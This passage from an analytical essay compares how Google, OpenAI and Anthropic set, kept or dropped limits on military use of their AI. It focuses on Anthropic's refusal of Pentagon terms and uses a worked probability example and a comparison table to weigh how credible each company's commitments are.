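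The terms each company had to accept also differed, though less than they first appear to. OpenAI announced nearly the same limits that Anthropic was defending. The disagreement was over whether the law should define them. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was a competitor involved in the dispute, but his criticism was fair as applied to the wording, because a promise to keep humans in control where current rules require it stops applying if the rules drop that requirement. OpenAI could answer that it had better means of enforcement. Its models ran in its own cloud with its own safeguards, whereas Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had to rely on a contract alone. A weaker promise may protect people better than a strict one if it is the only one the company can check.

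These explanations account for much of the contrast, especially why Google and OpenAI never had to make a dramatic choice. They account less well for Anthropic's decision after 24 February, because by then it could probably have obtained terms like OpenAI's and still claimed to have kept its principles.

### From one refusal to other constraints

Anthropic's willingness to risk billions over surveillance does not show that it would also pause a dangerous model or obey its trustees, because those decisions require different sacrifices. Anthropic lost a customer by refusing the Pentagon, but its research was unaffected, whereas a pause would slow that research. The refusal also set the company against an outsider, with its staff and much of the public on its side. If the trustees overruled management, the company's leaders would have to give way themselves.

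The events of that week illustrate the difference. On the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, Anthropic published a new version of its scaling policy that no longer included the general commitment to pause.

The refusal is still some evidence about the company's other promises, because the same people made them. Suppose an observer gives even odds that Anthropic is sincere about its military limits, and thinks the refusal is three times as likely if it is sincere as if it is not. After the refusal, the observer should put the probability of sincerity at 75 percent. Now suppose the chance that a developer is sincere about pausing is 60 percent if it is sincere about military limits and 40 percent if it is not. The probability that Anthropic is sincere about pausing then rises from 50 percent to only 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55 percent. These figures are invented, but the second increase will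 be small unless the two kinds of sincerity nearly always occur together.

### The military limits on the four tests

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | No weapons, and no surveillance that breaks international norms | No military uses | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |
| Known cost of keeping it | Perhaps one bid, in 2018 | None | An agreement worth up to $200 million, and a threat to billions in revenue |
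| Outcome | Removed in February 2025 | Removed in January 2024; narrower limits in the 2026 agreement | Kept, after Anthropic had dropped most other restrictions |
| Who could change it | Management | Management | Management |
| Publicity | Prominent pledge; removal explained in a post on another subject | Little publicity; removal described as a clarification | Refusal announced and defended in public |

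Anthropic is the only one of the three that kept a limit despite large, foreseeable losses. But it had loosened its limits more than its publicity suggested, having already conceded most of what the department wanted. The two remaining limits were also less absolute than the phrase "red lines" implies. The department's negotiator testified that Anthropic had offered in December to consider exceptions if officials telephoned for permission. He was defending the designation when he testified, but the offer is plausible. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because today's models are unreliable, so it could permit such weapons later without contradicting itself if someone other than Anthropic or its customer provided evidence that the models had become reliable.

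None of the companies gave an outsider the power to stop it from changing its limits on military use. Amodei and his colleagues could have quickly accepted the Pentagon's terms without a vote by the trustees. The founders' control of the general vote, which Anthropic describes in its share filing, now makes it harder for investors to push them into such a deal, but they could still choose one. Like the training delay of November 2026, the refusal was a costly decision by the people in charge at the time rather than an act of self-binding.

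Anthropic's refusal to give up these two limits seems about three times as likely if the company was sincere about them. The ratio would be higher if it had refused quietly, or if giving in had not threatened its reputation and its ability to keep staff. Google's removal of its pledge is perhaps one and a half times as likely if the pledge was mainly a signal. This ratio is low because the pledge lasted almost seven years and attitudes to defense work did change. OpenAI's ban is hardly evidence for either explanation. A company gains little trust from a line in its usage policies that few people have read, and a company that wanted to bind itself would not have put the limit in a document it could rewrite at any time. More likely, somebody at a small research company thought the ban prudent, and nobody had much reason to defend it once the Pentagon became a possible customer.
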